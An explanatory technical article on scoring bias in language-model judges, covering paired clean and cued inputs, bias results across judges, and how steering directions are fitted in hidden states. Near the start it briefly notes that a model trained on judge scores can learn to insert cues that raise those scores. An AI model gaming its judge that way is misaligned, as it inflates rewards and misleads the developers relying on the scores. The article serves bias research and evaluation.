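# Linear bias directions in language models that give scores: finding a direction, choosing its layer and setting its strength

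## How a language model produces a score, and what a bias direction is

Researchers call a language model a judge when they use it to score text, for example by asking it to rate an answer from 1 to 10. A judge's scores sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose someone adds a note to a correct answer, stating that only 19% of previous reviewers rated it highly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found that notes of this kind lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model made by Meta, from 5.84 to 4.28. Such a note is a surface cue, meaning a feature of the input that should not affect the score. The clean input is the question and answer without the cue, the cued input is the same question and answer with it, and the score shift is the cued score minus the clean score.

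Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks that judges grade, so a biased judge can change which system looks better. Judges' scores also serve as rewards during training, so a model can learn to produce whatever cues raise its judge's scores.

A linear bias direction is a vector that represents such a shift inside the judge. To produce a score, the model computes long lists of numbers, which differ between the clean input and the cued one. If the differences point in roughly the same direction across many inputs, a researcher can fit one vector to them. Adding this vector while the model runs should reproduce the bias on a clean input, and subtracting it should undo the bias on a cued one.

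### From the prompt to the score

The default prompt in Xu and colleagues' experiments tells the model that it is a very strict judge, places the answer between two markers, and asks for only a single integer. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in the prompt. At the start, each vector depends only on which token it represents.

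The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what each layer does in two steps. An attention block copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there:

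h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_l is a token's hidden state at layer l, meaning the vector for that token after the layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, while the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This makes steering possible, since a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 enters the same sum and becomes part of the input to all later layers.

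The last token before the score has the hidden state that matters most for the score. The model predicts the next token from this position. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, including a note at the end of the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore record this hidden state after every layer, which gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each input. When they instead averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt, the overall results were the same but the directions were noisier.

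After the last layer, three operations turn the hidden state into probabilities. The first is a normalisation, which in Llama models divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The second uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalised vector by a token's row, entry by entry, and summing the products gives that token's logit, an unnormalised score. The third is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

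Suppose only the tokens "5", "6" and "7" have any real chance, with logits of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.0. Their probabilities are then about 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Xu and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the score is 6. If a surface cue lowers the logit of "6" by 0.2, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and the score drops to 5. This small internal change moves the score by a full point, but in other cases a much larger change would not move it at all.

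Some researchers avoid these jumps by averaging. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) takes the score to be the mean of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, this mean falls only from 5.74 to 5.72. Tokenizers can complicate the calculation. Some attach a space to a digit, and some split "10" into "1" and "0", which mixes up the highest score with the lowest. If the judge writes out its reasoning before it scores, researchers must also find the right digit, since the reasoning may contain digits too. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, searches for the word "Score" and takes the first rating digit after it.

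### Directions and projections

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) for a clean input and (4, 3) for the cued input. Subtracting the clean state from the cued state gives (1, −1), which has length √2, or about 1.41. Dividing this difference by its length gives v = (0.71, −0.71). This is a unit vector, which means it has length 1 and specifies only a direction.

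The projection of a hidden state onto v measures how far the state lies along v. It is the dot product of the two, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the clean state this is 3 × 0.71 − 4 × 0.71 = −0.71, and for the cued state it is +0.71, so the cue moved the state 1.41 units along v. In a real model, researchers hope to find a v for which most cued inputs have a clearly higher projection than their clean partners. They can fit v in several ways, from averaging the differences to training a classifier.

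Both states in the example have length 5, and real hidden states also have similar lengths with and without a cue. Xu and colleagues compared the average lengths of clean and negatively cued states at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was under 2% and not statistically detectable at every layer before the last, where it reached 3.5%. They conclude that the bias lies in the vector's direction, not its length. That seems right, though the cue could still move the state a long way, since two vectors of the same length can be far apart.

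### The linear representation hypothesis

The expectation that a bias might correspond to a direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, though nothing guarantees that it will. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) begin its history with a 2013 discovery by Mikolov and colleagues about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The pattern was less general than it first looked, since GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis's current name spread after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic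 on how small networks store many features. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

People use the term "linear representation hypothesis" to mean different things. The strong version, that models represent all their features as directions, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that models represent some features as directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, so that it can turn out to be false.

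How a feature is defined can decide whether a linear probe finds it. Researchers used these probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a hidden state, to study a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The hidden states did encode the pieces linearly, but by which player owned them relative to the current turn rather than by color.

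Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that papers often conflate. The first is that a linear probe can read a feature from the hidden state, and the second is that the model uses this representation to produce its output. The first does not imply the second. This is a practical problem for judges, because a probe that separates cued inputs from clean ones may have detected only the presence of a note about reviewers, which any competent model will represent whether or not the note lowers the score. Many of the cues in Xu and colleagues' data did not change the score at all. To show that a direction is involved in scoring, a researcher has to change the hidden state and measure whether the score changes.

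### Steering

Steering means changing hidden states along a direction while the model runs, without touching its weights. The basic formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, v the direction, and α a number that sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual on h′. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the hidden states for two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and added the difference between them to the residual stream to change the tone of the model's writing. With judges the aim is to change a number. Other interventions exist, such as removing a direction altogether, but most of the evidence on scoring bias rests on this addition.

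In the two-dimensional example, α = 1.41 moves the clean state (3, 4) to the cued state (4, 3), and α = −1.41 moves it back. With α = 2.83, the clean state moves to (5, 2), twice as far as the cue moved it. With real inputs, the cue generally doesn't move the state exactly along v. Suppose that in a second pair the cue moves the state from (2, 5) to (3.5, 4.5). Subtracting 1.41v from the cued state gives (2.5, 5.5). This restores the component along v, but the state is still off by (0.5, 0.5). That error is at right angles to v, so no choice of α can correct it.

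Researchers who use this formula have to decide how long v should be. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect that they are being steered, keeps the length that results from averaging the differences, so α = 1 moves the hidden state as far as the average difference in the data. Xu and colleagues instead scale every vector to length 1, so α alone sets how far the state moves. This makes it fair to compare two vectors at the same α, because any difference in their effects must come from their directions.

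The drawback is that α no longer has an obvious value. An α of 10 is a large push if the hidden states at that layer have length 15 and a small one if they have length 200. So we have to choose a direction and a strength as well as a layer, and a good choice of one does not determine the others. Even a well-fitted direction may leave every score unchanged if the strength is too low to change the most probable token, and it may ruin the judge's output if the strength is too high.

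Researchers also can't calculate the right strength from the size of the bias alone. If they add αv after the last layer, its effect on the logits is easy to calculate. Ignoring normalisation, each logit changes by α times the dot product of v with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. If they add it at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the result. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows. The same αv can lower one answer's score by two points and leave another's unchanged, so researchers try a range of strengths and measure how the scores change.

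### Two measures of what happened to the scores

These measurements repeatedly use the Wasserstein distance and the Spearman rank correlation. The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution of scores into another. For two lists of the same length, it can be computed by sorting both lists, pairing the scores in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the gaps. The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the answers before and after. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. With n answers and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in each answer's rank.

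Take five answers with invented scores, and two things that steering might do to them:

| Answer | Original score | After a uniform drop | After a shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **W1 from the original** | | 1 | 0 |
| **Spearman correlation with the original** | | 1 | 0 |

In the uniform drop, every answer loses one point, so W1 is 1, but the order stays the same. In the shuffle, the same five scores go to different answers. The two sorted lists are identical, so W1 is 0 and doesn't detect the change, even though the new ranking is uncorrelated with the original. (The ranks change by 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1, the squares add up to 20, and the formula gives a correlation of exactly 0.)

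W1 also has no sign, so a rise of one point and a fall of one point both give 1. The change in the mean score shows the net direction, and its size can never exceed W1. For Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues report that unfavourable cues lowered the mean by 0.853 points, with a W1 of 0.863. The two figures are nearly equal, so almost all of the movement in the distribution was downward.

Rank preservation is the Spearman correlation between a judge's scores before and after steering. It does not measure how well the scores match the true quality of the answers, so a judge that ranked answers badly before steering can have a correlation of 1 and still rank them just as badly.

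## Paired inputs: showing that a score shift is a bias

To fit a bias direction, researchers first need examples where a bias changed the score. A low score alone doesn't show bias, since the answer may be bad. Researchers usually have the judge score two versions of each input, one clean and one with a cue that might bias the score. The quality of the answer is the same in both, so it can't explain the score shift.

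Xu and colleagues built such pairs from 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects including school mathematics, everyday reasoning, medicine, graduate-level science and social stereotypes. For each question, they picked one of six language models at random to write the clean answer. They then applied seven cues to every answer, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, which produced 63,000 cued answers. The seven judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and they gave scores from 1 to 10.

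One question describes a man lying on soft moss and looking up at the trees, and asks where he is. The clean answer is option B, "forest", because moss and trees are typically found there. The unfavourable version repeats this answer word for word and adds the note that 19% of previous reviewers rated it highly. In the favourable version the figure is 96%. The answer is equally correct in all three inputs.

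Four of the cues work like this, using a fixed template that leaves the answer unchanged. For the other three, a language model edits the text by inserting citations or "citation needed" marks, changing the length, or changing the tone.

### How far the scores moved

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's mean score, by 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B, 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and these averages overstate the rise because they leave out two favourable cues that lowered scores. With all seven favourable cues included, the rise for Llama-3.1-8B shrinks to 0.07 points.

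The effect depends heavily on the cue. The table gives the mean score shifts for Llama-3.1-8B on all 4,500 questions, where clean answers averaged 5.84. (The figures for the seven judges come from a test portion of the data, so the two sets do not match exactly.)

| Cue | Favourable version | Shift | Unfavourable version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Most reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | Few reviewers rated it highly | −1.56 |
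| Author's identity | "LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 | "known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Citations | A plausible academic reference | +0.02 | "citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened text | −0.60 |
| Revision | "carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw AI output, not reviewed | −0.57 |
| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral, scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional, scornful words | −0.07 |

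The size of the shift also depends on the subject of the question. The note about disapproving reviewers lowered scores by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, but by about 1.0 on medical questions. Missing citations lowered scores most on medical questions, by 1.25 points, compared with 0.42 on everyday reasoning. Attributing the answer to an extremist lowered scores by about two points on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and by 0.55 on school mathematics.

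Xu and colleagues conclude that judges lower scores for bad cues far more readily than they raise them for good ones. This could be because scores near the top of the scale have no room to rise. They reply that the asymmetry remains under a strict prompt that brings the clean average down to between 5 and 6. This only partly answers the objection, because the same prompt reserves scores of 7 and above for "truly exceptional answers". A judge that follows the prompt has little room to go above 6, although the claim of careful revision did raise the mean to 6.61.

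GPT-4.1 may also be less robust to cues than its results under the strict prompt suggest. With a prompt that only asked it to be fair, its clean scores averaged about 8.5 and unfavourable cues lowered them by 0.75 points, twice the drop under the strict prompt. When it also reasoned step by step before scoring, the drop was 0.86 points.

### Whether the shifts are errors

A note that most reviewers disliked an answer could be evidence about the answer. Someone grading a medical explanation they cannot check would be sensible to consider other reviewers' opinions. The judges may have been in a similar position. The prompt templates that Xu and colleagues print have a place for the answer but none for the question, although their formal definition of the judge includes both. If the judges really saw no question, they had less information and more reason to give weight to the note.

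The favourable reviewer note counts against this reading. A judge that treated the notes as evidence should have raised its score when the note said 96% of reviewers approved, but Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores on all nine benchmarks. Perhaps it marks down answers that include favourable reviews of themselves, which would also be sensible. The approving and disapproving notes differ in effect by 1.10 points, so their content matters. The comparison lacks a neutral note, such as one stating only that reviewers had read the answer, which would show how much of the drop comes from having any note at all.

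Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, included such a control. They tested judges that choose between two answers, and added notes about who had supposedly written one of the answers. For typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, notes naming groups such as refugees or Muslims changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and a note that the author was a software engineer changed 4.

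Xu and colleagues answer the objection with human ratings. Graduate students in computer science compared cued answers with their clean versions on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, using a scale from 1 (much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better). Six students rated the changes in length and tone, and three rated the notes about reviewers, citations, identity and revision. Each cue had 250 pairs, and each pair received three ratings. Every mean fell between 2.94 and 3.04.

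Xu and colleagues ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 points, because an ordinary significance test can also fail to find a difference when a study is small and noisy. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one checking whether the data rule out a true mean of 2.70 or lower and the other whether they rule out 3.30 or higher. The lowest mean was 2.94, for the overall quality of answers with changed length. The standard deviation across the 250 pairs was 0.55, so the standard error is 0.55/√250, or about 0.035. The mean is almost seven standard errors above 2.70 and even further below 3.30, so both tests succeed, as they would with half the margin.

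The calculation treats the 250 pairs as the sample, so it supports a conclusion about more pairs rated by the same three students, but not about how other people would respond. Suppose that raters differ in how much they care about such notes, and that their individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With three raters, the standard error is 0.2/√3, or 0.12, and the matching 90% confidence interval extends 0.34 points either way. That is wider than the margin, however many pairs the three students rate.

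The raters also had an easier task than the judges because they saw both versions. Where a template had only added a note, the two answers were identical, so the raters unsurprisingly called them equivalent. A closer comparison would give the clean and cued versions to different people and ask each person for a score from 1 to 10. The ratings are more useful for length and tone, where the editing might have made the text worse.

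The better reason to call these shifts a bias is that the template attached a bad review to every answer, good or bad, so the note carries no information about quality in this dataset. In practice, whoever submits an answer can write any note they like. A judge that responds to the note gives unreliable scores, even if its response would be reasonable for a reader who had grounds to trust the note.

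The next step, fitting a direction, uses only the pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least two points.

### Why comparisons alone cannot separate quality from taste

Many judges do not score answers one at a time but choose the better of two. It is tempting to collect a large number of such choices, note how long each answer is, and estimate the judge's taste for length statistically. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that this cannot work. (This is a different group from the one behind *Inside the Unfair Judge*.)

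They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, and add terms for bias. The probability that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is

P(a preferred) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and κ is its bias toward whichever answer comes first. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If we add an amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c, the two changes cancel in every comparison, so all the probabilities stay the same.

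In a small invented example of the damage, answers A and C are elaborate, B is terse, and the judge has no first-position bias (κ = 0).

| Answer | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (elaborate) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B (terse) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (elaborate) | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In both columns the judge prefers A to B 62% of the time, B to C 62% of the time and A to C 73% of the time. But the best answer is A if c = 0 and B if c = 1. More comparisons among these three answers would only measure the same percentages more precisely.

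There are two ways to learn about c. The first is to write a terse version of A with the same content and have the judge compare the two versions. Their quality is equal, so the result depends only on c. The judge will prefer the elaborate version 50% of the time if c = 0 and 73% of the time if c = 1. The second is to ask a trusted person whether A or B is better. If the person says B, then c must be above 0.5, since A's quality is 2 − c and B's is 1.5.

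Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this with four open judges. They measured how much the fit to the data worsens when c moves away from its best value while the qualities readjust freely. Without paired versions, the fit did not worsen in any of 48 sets of answers, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. With paired versions, the log-likelihood fell by 10.8 in the smallest sets, which makes the data almost 50,000 times less probable under the worse value, and by 172.7 in the largest.

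Software can still estimate c from unpaired comparisons, but the estimate depends on the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. Where that is false, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people have scored, longer summaries tend to be better. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries that the ranking found from 0.52 to 0.43. By contrast, on part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers are designed to look attractive, a correction fitted with the help of human labels raised agreement with those labels from 0.58 to 0.86.

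Xu, Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest testing the correction on a few trusted comparisons and applying it only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, this check never enabled the correction where length was a real sign of quality. With ten, however, it enabled the correction in only 34% of the cases where length was misleading.

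The same argument applies to scores from 1 to 10. If a model gives elaborate answers higher scores, it may prefer elaborate answers, or those answers may be better. Paired inputs avoid this problem only if the cue leaves quality unchanged. Adding a note to an answer doesn't change the answer's text, so the quality of that text is certain to stay the same. If a language model has shortened the answer, we have to assume that its quality hasn't changed.

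Position bias is easier to test, because swapping two answers leaves both texts unchanged. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that a judge must be wrong in at least one order if its verdict changes after a swap. Showing this requires no human labels.

### Which biases persist in the judges of 2026

Xu, Zeng and colleagues report that verbosity bias is strong in cheap judges and close to absent in the best ones. They gave fifteen judges factual answers in which elaboration was independent of correctness. The estimated preference for elaboration was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, meaning an elaborate answer would beat an equally good terse one about 86% of the time. It was 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, though the Opus result rests on a single set of 30 answers. Some other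 strong judges were not quite neutral, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.46. The exact values depend on the assumption that quality is independent of length, which holds by construction in this dataset. The comparison between judges is fair because they all saw the same kind of answers.

Other studies report mixed results on length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.01 or less between length and verdict in all 21 judges tested, including GPT-4o-mini. But it used ordinary answers without paired versions, so the figure doesn't separate a judge's preference for length from differences in the quality of the answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, favoured expanded answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026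 language-model judges penalised padding, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of text added. GPT-4o-mini preferred answers with authoritative-sounding elaboration in all of Xu, Zeng and colleagues' equal-content test pairs, but it marked down obvious filler. "Verbosity bias" is therefore a loose name for several reactions, which can have opposite signs.

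Results on position look contradictory as well. Lukassen and colleagues report that swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 in two judges from 2024. In Zarei and colleagues' study of news summaries, swapping reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts from judges that included DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini. The similarity of the answers probably explains the difference. Zarei and colleagues had forced all summaries to nearly the same length, and the summaries were so close to paraphrases of each other that the judges mostly favoured the one next to the article in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8's results fit this explanation. It found all the best answers in Xu, Zeng and colleagues' test, but its estimated position term implies that it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time.

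Lukassen and colleagues found that the newest judges react to tone and citations at least as strongly as judges did in 2024. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, however, tone had almost no effect on scores. The two results are compatible, because a small loss of points can reverse a close comparison. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. The judges were less likely to choose answers with invented references, some of them implausible, which may be sound judgment. Only a test with real references could show whether this reaction is a bias.

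*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges grading answers about images still show position and verbosity bias. Favouritism towards a judge's own model family can be small. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reports that it was below one point for three frontier judges.

The reviewer note, which had the largest effect on Llama-3.1-8B, now has much less effect when judges compare answers. No 2026 language-model judge met Lukassen and colleagues' threshold for a bias when told that 60–90% of people prefer the worse answer. Further training can bring the weakness back, however. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 more.

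A single example is poor evidence of bias, because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) gives an example in which a made-up 90% majority flipped the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5 but not those of five other judges. In the paper's position test, however, Haiku 4.5 also changed 116 of 438 verdicts when given the same prompt again with no cue.

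These newer tests of reviewer notes all use comparisons, so they do not show whether such a note still lowers a score on a 1-to-10 scale in the strongest judges. Xu and colleagues could examine hidden states only in open models, and the three they chose, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, had the largest score drops.

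## Fitting a direction to hidden states

Xu and colleagues fit a separate vector for each cue at each layer of the judge. For each pair of inputs, they subtract the last token's clean hidden state from the cued one:

Δ_i = h(cued input i) − h(clean input i)

The differences vary from pair to pair, so fitting a direction requires choosing which pairs to use and how to reduce their differences to a single direction.

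### Choosing the pairs

A pair counts only if the cue moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. With an unfavourable cue, for example, a score of 6 must fall to 4 or lower. Xu and colleagues compare this selection to a case-control study. They argue that if a cue left the score unchanged, there is no biased score for a direction to explain.

The rule affects what the vector can contain. An answer that scored 1 or 2 without the cue can't lose two points, so the pairs for unfavourable cues include only answers that originally scored 3 or more. Every cued input in these pairs also scored lower than its clean partner, so the differences must include whatever separates a state that leads to "4" from one that leads to "6". This part may have little to do with the particular cue, and a vector made up mostly of it would lower scores when added to any input.

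The threshold also throws information away, since a drop of five points counts no more than a drop of two, and a drop of one point doesn't count at all. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used weights instead. They asked models to name the gender indicated in a sentence, and defined s as the probability of a female answer minus that of a male answer. Sentences with s between −0.05 and 0.05 counted as neutral. For the female side they computed

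v_F = Σ s(h − h̄_neutral) / Σ s

so that a sentence with a strong lean counts for more, and each state is measured from the average neutral state. They did the same for the male side, scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted one from the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the projections onto the resulting vector had a correlation of 0.98 with s, against 0.84 for a plain difference of means. The weighted version did better in six of eight models and about equally well in the other two. Part of the gap may come from the layer, which they chose separately for each method. A study of judges could weight each difference by its score shift in the same way.

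### Three summaries of the differences

The simplest estimator is the mean of the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ Δ_i

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if we add the same vector v to every clean state, the mean difference minimises the average squared distance to the cued partners. (If Δ_i is the cued state minus its clean partner, the average of ‖Δ_i − v‖² has a derivative of zero only where v equals the mean of the Δ_i.) This distance measures error in the hidden states, not in the scores. It gives an error the same weight in every dimension, including dimensions that have no effect on the score.

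The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances rather than the sum of their squares:

v = the vector that minimises Σ ‖Δ_i − v‖

The geometric median of the differences is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. Suppose four pairs each have a difference of (1, 0) and a fifth has (1, 20). The mean is (1, 4), which points mostly along the second dimension because of a single pair, but the geometric median is still (1, 0). No formula gives the geometric median directly, so Xu and colleagues use Weiszfeld's method, which repeatedly averages the differences, giving each one a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.

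The third estimator is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary the most:

v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v · (Δ_i − Δ̄))²

Here Δ̄ is the mean difference, and subtracting it is called centring. Centring can completely change the first principal component. For example, the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1) have mean (2, 0), so the cue consistently moves the state along the first dimension. Centring leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which vary only along the second dimension, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean. Without centring, the squares add up to 12 in the first dimension and 2 in the second, so the component is (1, 0), the same direction as the mean.

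The software library *EasySteer* (2025) offers two versions of this method. One applies principal component analysis to the differences, which standard software centres automatically. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its hidden states, leaving Δ/2 and −Δ/2. These average to zero, so centring doesn't change them, and the example gives (1, 0). Because v and −v are equally good principal components, the library picks the sign that gives the positive examples a higher average projection than the negative ones. This rule doesn't determine the sign of the centred component (0, 1) in the example, because the two groups have equal average projections.

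The problem also arises in real models. Im and Li compared estimators on seven behaviours of an older Llama chat model, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. Steering with the mean difference did better on all seven than steering with the principal component of the differences. It produced the intended answer to 62–90% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the behaviour, compared with 32–68% for the principal component. When they plotted the hidden states for one behaviour, the two groups differed along a line nearly at right angles to the principal component.

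Xu and colleagues state in their appendix that they computed all three summaries on "centered" differences, and that the principal component comes from the centred matrix. This can't be literally true for the mean, because differences with their own mean subtracted average to zero, and a zero vector has no direction. Perhaps they subtracted something else, or "centered" applies only to the principal component.

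The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The component and the mean have a cosine of 0.94, so they point in nearly the same direction. This would be unsurprising if the differences weren't centred, but if they were, it would mean that the pairs differ mainly in how far the cue moves the state along a shared direction. For instance, differences of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0) have the component (1, 0) whether or not we centre them. With centring, the component describes how the strength of the cue's effect varies between inputs, so its match with the average effect would be a finding about the judge.

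### Three boundaries between groups

The other three estimators fit a flat boundary between two groups of hidden states instead of using the differences. They take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. One group contains the clean states, and the other contains cued states that passed the two-point threshold and lie far from the clean ones.

To measure how far, Xu and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the clean states spread in each direction:

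d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the clean states and Σ is their covariance matrix, with the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariances between dimensions elsewhere. Suppose μ is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 1, with no covariance. The point (2, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from μ, because the standard deviation in that dimension is 2. The point (0, 2) is at the same Euclidean distance from μ, but its Mahalanobis distance is 2 because the standard deviation in that dimension is 1.

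Xu and colleagues set a cutoff at the 90th percentile of this distance among the clean states and keep only the cued states beyond it. By definition, 10% of clean states are beyond the cutoff, while the share of unfavourably cued states beyond it rose from 32% at layer 5 to 87% at layer 31.

The formula uses the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist if there are fewer examples than dimensions. The training set has only 1,350 questions (45% of those in the six benchmarks it draws on), and the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The pseudo-inverse, a common workaround that ignores directions with no measured variance, would put all 1,350 clean states at exactly the same distance from their mean, about 36.7, so the 90th percentile would be meaningless. Σ therefore has to be adjusted, and the choice of adjustment affects which cued states count as distant. Xu and colleagues specify automatic shrinkage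 for the linear discriminant, which mixes the measured covariance with a simpler matrix, but they don't specify how they handled Σ for the distance.

The linear discriminant looks for the direction that best separates the group means relative to the spread within each group. If δ is the difference between the two means and S_W the covariance within the groups, it maximises

(v · δ)² / (vᵀ S_W v)

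The solution, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes, is proportional to S_W⁻¹δ. Take δ = (1, 1) and the same variances as before, 4 and 1. Dividing each entry of δ by its variance gives (0.25, 1). The discriminant relies mostly on the second dimension because the groups are equally far apart in both, but the first is noisier. Its cosine with the mean difference is

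(0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√1.0625 × √2) = 0.86

The discriminant separates the groups better than the mean difference does. If both groups follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the means sorts 71% of the states correctly along the discriminant and 67% along the mean difference. But the discriminant is worse for moving one group onto the other. Adding the mean difference takes the first group's mean exactly to the second's, while the closest shift along the discriminant, (0.29, 1.18), misses (1, 1) by 0.73 units.

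The logistic classifier predicts which group a state belongs to. With y = 1 for the distant cued states and y = −1 for the clean ones, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ c_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w · h_i + b)))

The first term keeps the weights w small, and C determines how much classification errors matter relative to the first term. Xu and colleagues set C to 1. The weights c_i make the two groups count equally even if one is larger. The direction is w/‖w‖, and b only shifts the boundary.

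The support vector machine replaces the logarithm with a penalty that is zero for any state on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin:

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w · h_i + b))²

Only states near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the vector, whereas the discriminant depends on the means and covariance of all the states.

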